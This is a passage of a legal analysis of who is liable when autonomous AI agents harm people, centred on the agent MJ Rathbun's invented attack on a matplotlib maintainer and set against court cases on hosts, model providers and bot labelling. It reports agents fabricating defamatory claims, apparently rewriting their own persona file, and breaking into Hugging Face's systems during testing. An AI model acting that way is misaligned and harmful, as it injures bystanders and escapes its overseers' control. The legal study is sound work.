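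Some European hosts have been held liable without first being notified of the posts. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), readers of the news site Delfi had posted threats and hateful abuse about a ferry company's main shareholder. Delfi had a word filter and removed the comments on the day he complained, about six weeks after they appeared. The Estonian courts still ordered it to pay him the equivalent of €320. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, found that this did not violate Delfi's freedom of expression. It gave weight to Delfi's commercial interest in comments, the difficulty of identifying the commenters and the extreme content.

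The ruling allows countries to impose such liability but doesn't require them to. The judges said the case didn't concern discussion forums, social media or hobby sites. In a Hungarian case the following year, the same court sided with the hosts because the comments were merely offensive. A news site that lets unsupervised agents comment anonymously therefore runs a real risk of liability for threats and incitement, but a much smaller one for posts as mild as MJ Rathbun's.

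### Russmedia and the data-protection route

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice recognized another situation in which the hosting exemption does not protect a site (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and showing her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia only a host.

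Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour, about as promptly as the hosting rules could require. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't enough under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that the hosting exemption was no defence. Russmedia was a "controller" of the woman's personal data, meaning that it helped to decide why and how the data were used. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. Otherwise, it had to refuse the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applied.

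Lawyers disagree about how many sites the Russmedia ruling covers. The judges relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let it copy, modify and pass on whatever users posted. Reed Smith, a law firm, suggests that a platform with narrower terms might fall outside the ruling, while Taylor Wessing (2025), another firm, struggled to think of any platform for user content that would. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, thinks any one of the Court's reasons might be enough, and sees no basis for limiting them to advertisements. The broader reading looks more likely, since most large sites have terms like Russmedia's and earn money from what users post.

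But the duty to check in advance applies to sensitive data, which in the GDPR includes health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Calling a maintainer insecure about his job doesn't obviously qualify. If an agent searched the web for a target's past and then announced that he was mentally ill, that claim would qualify much more clearly, and Woods notes that it would count as sensitive whether or not it was true. An agent attacking someone is not the person described and won't have that person's consent.

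It's also unclear how a forum could find these posts without scanning everything, and article 8 appears to say it doesn't have to do that. Woods notes that the Court said this wasn't general monitoring but didn't explain why. The case also arose under the older E-Commerce Directive, and the Digital Services Act doesn't repeat all of its wording.

### The United Kingdom

UK courts may take account of *Russmedia* but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit. Among the UK's own rules for hosts, section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, which applies in England and Wales, suits this problem unusually well. It gives website operators a defence to defamation claims over statements they didn't post. The defence fails if the claimant couldn't identify the poster and sent a proper notice of complaint, but the operator didn't follow the set procedure.

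The procedure gives the operator 48 hours to contact the poster, who then has about five days to reply. A poster who wants the statement to stay up must give the operator a full name and postal address. Without a satisfactory reply, the operator must remove the statement or lose the defence. An absent deployer might easily miss the deadline to reply. An agent that reads its own email could answer in seconds, but if it gave an obviously false address, the operator would have to treat its answer as no reply.

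The Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, reduce that risk and take illegal material down swiftly once they know of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. "Illegal" here means criminal, so the duties cover harassment and threats but not ordinary libel. Under the Act, the target can't sue the site for damages. They can complain to the site and tell Ofcom, which supervises sites' systems but doesn't rule on individual posts.

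In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom told online services that AI-generated text, images and video that users share are regulated in the same way as human-made content.

### Who is the "other" provider when software wrote the words?

In the United States, *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (U.S. Congress, 1996) protects a host from liability for information supplied by "another information content provider". It defines that provider as "any person or entity" responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

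A target could argue that an agent's post has no such provider. Software isn't a legal person or, in the usual sense, an entity. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026). On this argument, if the deployer didn't choose the words or know about them, nobody outside the site provided them. The host would then lose its immunity, which depends on the content coming from "another" provider. Morrison & Foerster's *Social Links* predicts that plaintiffs will make this argument against Moltbook.

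The host's answer is that the definition covers anyone responsible even in part for the creation or "development" of the content, whether or not they chose the words. MJ Rathbun's deployer picked the models, supplied at least some of the persona file and told the agent to blog. The companies behind the models are entities too. In the *Amazon v. Perplexity* litigation, the Ninth Circuit likewise attributed the access to Amazon's site to a person rather than the software, and Techdirt remarked that the challenge is working out which person. A host like GitHub only has to show that someone else was responsible, not whether it was the deployer or the model company.

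Hosts also have a practical argument for immunity. Sites often can't tell how much of a post a human wrote, as Moltbook showed. If immunity depended on that, a court would have to investigate how each post was written before it could dismiss the claim, and section 230 would protect hosts mainly when people admitted to writing the insults themselves.

So an ordinary host should keep its immunity for agents' posts, although no court appears to have decided the point. The host's interests conflict with the deployer's, because the more persuasively the deployer denies involvement, the weaker the host's argument that the deployer was the provider. Even a host that lost its immunity wouldn't automatically be liable. Without section 230, traditional libel law would generally treat it as a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. That would put the target in roughly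 the position Zeran wanted.

Deployers may try to claim section 230 immunity, because the law protects users of online services as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to someone who posted another person's article on a message board. If an agent merely reposts a libel that a stranger wrote, its deployer might have the same protection. If the agent composed the post, the deployer would have to argue that the model company supplied the words and that the deployer had no part in developing them. That is difficult to argue after writing the agent's persona file. A claim of immunity by the model's maker would be even more doubtful.

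The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar gap. It shields hosts from liability for information provided by a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person. A court would very likely treat the deployer as that recipient. The UK's Online Safety Act covers bots directly. User content includes whatever a user posts by means of an automated tool, and a bot can itself count as a user if the site's operator doesn't control it. When a site has to judge whether a bot's post is criminal, it considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. That is a fiction in a case like MJ Rathbun's, but it gives moderators a basis for deciding.

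### A forum, Moltbook and Grok

These arguments work best for a site like GitHub or an astronomy forum, which gives everyone the same empty text box and does not run the agents that post there. They get weaker when the site is more involved with the agent.

Morrison & Foerster suggest that a platform that built and deployed the agents would arguably be partly responsible for what they say, and that a plaintiff could challenge the agents' design instead of the failure to delete a post. But the firm also notes that Moltbook's agents use outside models and connect to the site through software. Someone other than Moltbook deployed most of them. Moltbook did invite them in, though. Simon Willison described in January 2026 how agents joined by installing a file of instructions from Moltbook, which told them to come back every few hours for more. That is more involvement than GitHub has. Under the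 *Roommates* test, a general instruction to check in and post something is still close to the open comments box, but an instruction to name and mock an agent's least favourite human would be much closer to the questionnaire.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook. Within days the site had new terms. According to Digital Today, they state that agents have no legal rights and that users must take full responsibility for what their agents do. Such terms can't bind a target who never signed up, and a site can't use them to disclaim responsibility for its own contribution. But they help the site show that another responsible person is behind each agent.

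X's legal position is weakest when its own bot makes the statement. Users of X can tag Grok, a chatbot from the same corporate group, and ask whether a post is true. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, contrasts this with a user uploading a fake image made elsewhere, which X only hosts. When Grok answers, the platform's own system produces a new statement. Suppose someone had posted a link to the attack on Shambaugh and asked Grok whether he was really a bigot, and Grok had confidently said yes and invented an example. Shambaugh could sue over Grok's answer rather than the link.

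X could reply that Grok's answers depend on users' prompts and on other people's writing. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* gives similar reasons for doubting that a chatbot is the sole speaker of its output. But being responsible "in part" is enough for X to lose the immunity. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, told Reason in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that a service must not have helped create or develop the content. Villanueva thinks X has a better case where Grok only restates a question or brings up someone else's reporting, and adds that no court has yet set a clear rule. In the EU, the hosting exemption covers information that users provide, so it would be hard to apply to Grok's own answer.

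The same distinction can apply to an ordinary forum that adds an AI feature. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* compares a host to the owner of a water pipe and discusses what happens when the owner adds water of its own. A site that only shows an agent's attack is carrying someone else's content. If it also generates a summary headed "Maintainer accused of discrimination", it has added content of its own, and the summary might be defamatory even if readers would have recognised the original as a rant.

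### What hosts demand of agent accounts

Hosts can impose stricter rules than the law does, and in the United States they can generally enforce them with little legal risk. Section 230 protects good-faith removal of material that a host considers harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and courts have read its main sentence to cover removal decisions too, so a deployer whose agent loses its account has little legal recourse. EU law requires a host to give affected users a statement of reasons, but it doesn't give agents a right to post.

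GitHub's ordinary terms require a human to create each account and make that person responsible for anything that happens under it. Its corporate terms define a "machine account" as one used only for automated tasks, which an individual human registers and is responsible for. If MJ Rathbun's deployer followed these rules, they accepted responsibility for the agent before it posted anything. But they made that promise to GitHub, so Shambaugh probably couldn't sue on it. The promise also didn't give him the deployer's name, because the machine-account rule requires a valid email address and doesn't mention a public name.

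Reddit has concentrated on telling readers whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a post of 25 March 2026, "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", in which Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a standard label for permitted automated accounts. The label, "[App]", began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Unlabelled bots that Reddit detects face restrictions or bans. Social Media Today quotes Huffman's warning that signs of automation "(hi, web agents)" may lead Reddit to ask an account to confirm that a person is behind it. Reddit plans to do this without learning the person's real identity, which protects ordinary users' privacy but also means a deployer could pass the check and remain unknown to a target.

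English Wikipedia's long-standing bot policy requires the operator to get approval before an automated account starts editing, to be identifiable on the account's page by their own Wikipedia username, and to take responsibility for its edits. TomWikiAssist had no approval, so editors could block it on that ground without debating whether it was conscious, sincere or a hoax. In March 2026 English Wikipedia also barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, apart from a few uses such as light copyediting.

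The only large removal figure comes from Reddit, which takes down about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost. The figure doesn't show how many were personal AI agents, since simple spam accounts are cheap to create by the thousand, or how many agents Reddit missed. The moderators of r/changemyview learned about the University of Zurich's accounts because the researchers told them. A system looking for bots is most likely to leave up the accounts with the most convincing life stories.

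GitHub's handling of MJ Rathbun is harder to judge. Shambaugh doesn't describe GitHub removing the attack, and he wanted the agent's account kept as evidence. Deleting a post quickly may help the target's reputation but leave them with less evidence to show a court, so the host's best response is probably to hide the post from the public and keep the data.

Matplotlib, which uses GitHub as its host and is itself a host to its contributors, had the strictest rule of all, requiring a human in the loop for new code. The maintainers had adopted the rule because people were pasting in poor code from AI tools, and the problem got worse in early 2026 when agents began to submit code by themselves. The rule kept out the code from the agent MJ Rathbun, but the agent published its reply on a blog where nobody had to approve posts.

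## When does the model provider or the framework maker have to answer?

GitHub hosted the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but some company's language model wrote it. That company almost certainly has more money than the deployer and would be much easier to find once identified. The target would first have to work out which company it was, since MJ Rathbun's deployer switched between several providers. A target could sue the company for defamation, on the theory that the model's words are the company's, or claim that the model is a defective product. American courts have heard both kinds of claim, though so far mainly about chatbots' answers to users' questions.

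### The defamation suits so far

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters argued that the company was careless to release a program it knew would invent facts. According to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* by Goldman, the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would let a company run such a model without being liable for its mistakes. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI did less, but he offered no evidence on either point.

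That reasoning would protect any provider that takes about as much care as its competitors. But Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss and didn't challenge OpenAI's expert on the company's precautions. Goldman also points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard.

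The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August without a ruling, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta about bias in AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware. He alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

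In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had identified nobody who saw or believed the statements and had not shown actual malice. The judge refused in July 2026, relying on ordinary defamation precedents and leaving the new questions about AI for later. She also let stand Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built bias against him into the model, although he says he learned this from the chatbot.

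The ruling means only that Starbuck's allegations could support a claim if he proves them, and Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive, as Volokh and Bambauer discuss in *Can AI Libel You?*. Providers should still be worried by his allegation that Google kept publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that this might be enough to show actual malice, because the knowledge would belong to the company and not to the software.

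Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has the strongest facts of any of these plaintiffs. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed a run of cancelled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers explained that they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the firm over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the firm. The claim appeared in Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results. The Overview cited sources for the claim, but Wolf River says none of them contained it.

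One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River, which has estimated its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as much stronger than some earlier ones, because the firm seems to be a private plaintiff with measurable losses. So far the courts have ruled mainly on where to hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had tried to move it too late.

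A Munich court has gone further and treated an AI Overview as Google's own words, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. People who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam" got a summary saying the companies had dubious business practices. The software had confused the two companies with others, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, and the court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google is contesting the decision, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

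### How an agent's post differs

In each of these cases, the company's own product showed the false statement to a reader. The matplotlib attack took a longer route.

| | Chatbot answer or search summary | MJ Rathbun's post |
|---|---|---|
| Who first receives the model's text | The person who asked | OpenClaw, on the deployer's machine |
| Who sees it | Usually one user at a time | Anyone who follows a link |
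| What shaped it besides the model | The user's question and sometimes web pages | The persona file, the memory, the task and whatever the agent had read |
| Warnings about errors | Often close to the answer | None from the provider |
| What the company can do after a complaint | Correct later answers | Refuse the customer's later requests, but not remove the post |

The wide audience helps the target's claim, since MJ Rathbun's readers never saw the kind of warning that protected OpenAI in Walters's lawsuit. Tedone expects the real test for courts to be claims like this, in which a falsehood spreads widely and people rely on it.

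It's harder to show that the provider published anything. If the deployer told the truth, no human read the provider's text until OpenClaw had put it online, so the target would have to hold the provider responsible for what its customer's software did next. American law allows this when the original speaker could reasonably expect someone to repeat the statement. A provider can reasonably expect publication when its model returns a request to publish a blog post. But judges developed this rule for gossips and newspaper sources, and the provider would reply that its customer chose to connect the model to a blog. Who publishes an AI-generated statement is also one of the hardest open questions in England and Wales, according to Tedone.

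The target would also have to prove fault, and Starbuck's argument that Google ignored his complaints is harder to apply to an agent. Google's chatbot allegedly repeated falsehoods about him for a long time, so Google could expect more of them once he complained. An agent usually denounces someone only once, and the provider learns of it after the damage is done, if at all. A complaint would matter more if the same customer's agent attacked the same person again.

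The provider can blame whoever wrote the persona file, but how well this works depends on what the file says. If a deployer writes "accuse this man of taking bribes", the falsehood comes from the deployer. The instruction in MJ Rathbun's persona file to have strong opinions may explain the tone of the attack, but not the invented details, which apparently came from the model.

### Does section 230 cover text that a model composed?

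A provider sued in the United States could also claim immunity under section 230, which covers information that somebody else provided. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes text that the provider's own model generated.

The companies' best argument for immunity is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false claim didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The remix theory would also let a newspaper columnist claim immunity, since human speech, as Volokh observes in a point the article cites, also consists of rearranged words that the speaker has met before.

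Volokh and Bambauer conclude that section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but his remark isn't binding. Bloomberg Government reports that courts have begun to distinguish between hosting other people's content and generating it. The American defamation suits above don't settle whether section 230 protects AI-generated content, because their reported reasoning doesn't rest on it.

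Henderson and colleagues think liability depends on how the system works. A system that can only display quotations from existing pages is close to a search engine, while a model that writes freely can produce an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. Many systems fall between the two because they look up pages and then write about them, as MJ Rathbun did when it searched the web for information about Shambaugh. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI companies. They want the law to be based on a close look at the technology and to reward specific investments in making models safer.

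Agents complicate this because they often repeat what somebody else told them. The accusation against the fictitious Haman Harasha, for instance, came from a researcher, so the provider of the model that repeated it would have a good claim to immunity. The provider's claim would be weak if its model invented the details, as seems to have happened in Shambaugh's case. Pointing to the deployer's persona file wouldn't help, because a provider that is even partly responsible loses its immunity.

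### Suing over the product instead of the words

A target might try to avoid these problems by arguing that the model is a defective product. Under American product liability law, they would have to prove that a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, caused the harm, but not that the company knew a statement was false.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* made it look possible to hold an AI company liable for harm linked to its chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and in July the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records. The parties agreed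 to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

The judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia complained about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages. She did not extend this to the ideas and expressions in the conversations. (She also wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.)

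This distinction is a serious obstacle for Shambaugh, because the content of a post hurt him. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became so ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that they needed liver transplants, but the judges held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book. Shambaugh would therefore have to complain about the product's features, for instance that the model will research a named private person and send the result to a publishing tool without checking it.

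If a court accepted that, Shambaugh would have some evidence of a design defect. Claimants in many American states must show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. Shambaugh reported that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when someone asks through their ordinary websites. If one of those companies' models wrote the post for an agent, the company would have to explain why it hadn't applied the same restraint there. He would first have to find out which model wrote it.

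A claim that the provider failed to warn is weaker. Warnings are mainly for users, and a bystander who never used the product can't act on one. MJ Rathbun's deployer already knew enough to isolate the agent from their own data.

Providers often answer product claims by saying that the customer misused the product. De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports that OpenAI did this when it was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The company said that he had circumvented its safeguards. But American manufacturers generally remain liable for misuse that they could reasonably have foreseen. The defence would suit a provider whose customer had used an elaborate jailbreak, but MJ Rathbun's persona file contained no jailbreak. Providers can easily foresee that customers will ask an agent to be opinionated and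 persistent.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that developers can't know exactly how people use their products. He compares them to Microsoft, which isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel. But a company that hosts a model is more involved than Microsoft is, because it receives the persona file and the task with each request, and its model writes the words that cause the harm. The company may not know what the text says, since it receives it automatically, but if it could screen the text, it has less excuse for not knowing than the maker of a spreadsheet does.

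A provider could also argue that it supplied only a component. The judge in *Garcia* let claims proceed against Google as a component supplier because Google had allegedly taken a substantial part in building its technology into the app. A company that sells model access to anyone, including people who run OpenClaw, has done much less to build the agent.

Lawyers now bring such product claims regularly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. A California judge has grouped several suits for joint handling in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to De Vynck, no American suit over harm from chatbots had gone to trial by July 2026.

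The best-known of these suits concern deaths. Strict product liability in the United States covers harm to people and property, but not to reputation. According to Bloomberg Government's article, plaintiffs will probably still argue that a system is defective if it predictably generates harmful falsehoods. That argument would probably face the same constitutional objection as Falwell's claim for emotional distress.

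### What the EU's new product rules leave out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers download or use over the internet. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the attack on Shambaugh.

Claimants under the Directive need to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party, such as the deployer, contributed to the harm. These rules would greatly help people targeted by an agent if the Directive covered the kind of harm they suffer.

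The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses that property only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It doesn't list damage to reputation, and its recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A target who loses a job because of an agent's lies therefore has no claim under the Directive. A target who develops diagnosable depression after a month of daily attacks might have one, but would still have to show that the product was defective.

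Even then, the provider could argue that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The Court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A court could decide that this ruling doesn't apply to a model because, unlike a printed newspaper, a model generates new text for each customer.

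Each country's own law still governs harm to reputation alone, as in the Munich case. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a similar gap, since it covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property.

### The Hugging Face suits

Two Californian lawsuits concern what agents did rather than what a chatbot said. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and it wants an injunction, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

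California's attorney general filed a separate suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests.

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those words cover deployers as well as model providers, so MJ Rathbun's deployer couldn't escape a Californian claim just by saying that the agent acted alone. The target would still have to prove the wrong itself, which in a defamation case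 includes a false statement and fault. Defendants may also dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was to blame.

A provider would rely heavily on that last point if a customer had been running the agent. LASST can argue that OpenAI was "both the developer and deployer", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents on its own systems and, according to the complaint, left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. With a personal agent, the provider trains the model, but a hobbyist chooses the task, tools and schedule. Gabriel Weil, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, gives De Vynck a business example in which an owner tells an agent to increase profits and it commits fraud, leaving open whether the owner or the developer should pay.

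A win for LASST would mainly establish that whoever runs an agent answers for its break-ins. That would help Shambaugh more against MJ Rathbun's deployer than against the company behind its model. Even against the deployer, it might not help much, because claims over speech face constitutional limits that hacking claims don't. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

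### The framework maker

OpenClaw's makers contributed only the free software that connected the model to a blog and a schedule.

The right defendant for a claim over OpenClaw's design would depend on the date of the post. Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created OpenClaw, was still running the project when MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. He joined OpenAI a few days later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. The OpenClaw Foundation now controls the project. OpenAI's support alone wouldn't make OpenAI liable for the design. A claimant would need to show that OpenAI decides what goes into the software.

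A target's best argument against the framework maker concerns OpenClaw's default persona file and loose approval settings. A maker who ships these defaults today knows about the matplotlib case and could require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person.

The argument is weaker for the attack on Shambaugh. An instruction to "have opinions" is very different from an instruction to denounce someone, and MJ Rathbun's file had gone well beyond the default. The default file also includes an invitation for the model to rewrite it, which is more troubling because the agent may have added "Don't stand down" on its own. The maker would say that a careful deployer would have noticed such a change.

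American courts are also reluctant to treat the supplier of a general-purpose service as an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided a terrorist attack simply by offering their services to everyone, including supporters of Islamic State. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on ordinary tort principles. A framework maker that advertised its software for harassing people would have a much weaker defense.

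OpenClaw's licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage. The disclaimer doesn't bind Shambaugh, who never accepted the licence. But it could bind the deployer, so a deployer who had to pay Shambaugh would struggle to recover the money from OpenClaw's maker.

Giving the software away also protects its makers from most product claims. Strict product liability in the United States applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it is unlikely to cover a hobby project. The EU's new Directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a paid product becomes liable for the software's defects. A firm that sells ready-made OpenClaw agents is therefore a better defendant than the volunteers who wrote the code, and if it runs the agents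 on its own servers, it may also have the transcripts. A target who sued the volunteers would have to rely on ordinary negligence and persuade a court that the volunteers owed a duty to strangers whom other people's agents might insult.

### Models that anyone can download

If a deployer runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the model's developer receives no prompts, has no customer account to close and can't change the deployer's copy. Sacks's argument that developers don't know how people use their products is much stronger in this case. Even if someone complains to the developer, it can't use that information to stop the next post.

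A developer that releases a model's weights still trained the model, so a claim about its design remains possible in principle. Arguably, a developer that can't fix a model after release should test it more carefully beforehand. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and the developer would then blame that change. American courts often accept substantial alteration as a defence. Under the EU Directive, a business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who does this privately does not. California's ban on the autonomy defence covers hobbyists too, because it applies to anyone who modified the AI.

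It isn't clear how far the Directive's exclusion for free software protects companies that release model weights. Some release them to attract customers to a paid service, which looks like commercial activity, and some licences restrict what people may do with the model. A university that publishes a model for research has a much stronger claim to the exclusion.

Many deployers who choose an open-weight model rent access to it from a hosting company instead of running it at home. That company receives the persona file and the prompts, and it can refuse further requests, much as OpenAI or Anthropic could. The company didn't train the model, so a target would have to sue over how it ran the service, and would probably need to show that it had ignored a warning about that customer.

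## Must the agent say that it is an AI, and for whom it acts?

MJ Rathbun never pretended to be human. Scott Shambaugh knew straight away that software was attacking him, but he didn't know whose software it was. A bot-labelling law could require disclosure of either fact. For a target, such a law would have a big advantage over defamation and product liability, because the target would only need to show that the label was missing, without having to find a false statement, prove damage or show that anyone was careless.

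American states mostly require a bot to identify itself only when somebody is selling something, and their laws don't generally require it to name its deployer. EU law as written goes further, but it's unclear who has to obey it when a hobbyist assembles an agent at home.

### California's BOT Act

The best-known American bot-labelling law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), predates ChatGPT by several years. Most of the clauses in its prohibition limit what it covers.

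- A "bot" is an automated online account whose posts and actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". An agent with its own account and schedule fits this well. An agent that shares its deployer's account may not, if the deployer also posts there.
- The Act applies to any "person" who uses a bot, which includes private individuals as well as companies. It covers any public website, so a small forum or the agent's own blog counts.
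- The bot must communicate or interact with someone in California.
- The person using the bot must intend to mislead that reader about its artificial identity. A deployer who never thought about the matter has no such intent.
- The purpose must be to deceive the reader knowingly about the content of the communication. Hiding that the author is a bot isn't enough if the deployer believes the message itself is honest.
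- The deception must aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A deployer who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot isn't liable at all.

The last item in the list excludes most harassment. An agent could pose as a maintainer's disgusted former colleague and denounce him every day for a month without breaking the BOT Act, provided it sold nothing and stayed out of elections. The Act would reach an agent that posed as a diner and invented a case of food poisoning to send customers to a rival restaurant. (It doesn't define "election", so somebody could try applying it to a forum's vote for moderators, but a court would probably read the word to mean public elections.)

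Even where the BOT Act applies, a target can't sue under it directly. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that regulators and plaintiffs may try California's unfair competition law instead. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and Shambaugh has reported no such loss. The BOT Act also places no duty on the companies that host the bot's posts.

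### The bill that would have widened it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the requirements about intent, sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot on first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't try to mislead people about this. Public prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation. The bill didn't define a violation, but if each new reader counted as one, an undisclosed agent that replied to 200 people could have cost its deployer $200,000.

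An early version of California's AB 410 placed these duties on the bot itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the campaign group Oakland Privacy worried that the bill's definitions might imply that AI bots were persons. The bill's author, Lori Wilson, agreed to put liability on the people who develop and deploy bots, and to exempt bots that work under some human oversight. That exemption might have protected the University of Zurich researchers, who said they had checked every comment.

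The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate's judiciary committee approved it 13 to 0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) lists Microsoft as a supporter. The bill then went to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, which examines costs. That committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts from new lawsuits, and the committee held the bill on 29 August 2025.

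AB 410 almost certainly died there, because the legislative session ended on 31 August 2026 and unfinished bills lapse with it. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a survey by the law firm Wiley, doesn't list AB 410 among the notable bills that passed, though it does list AB 1609, which requires large businesses to notify customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

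### Can an American state compel the label?

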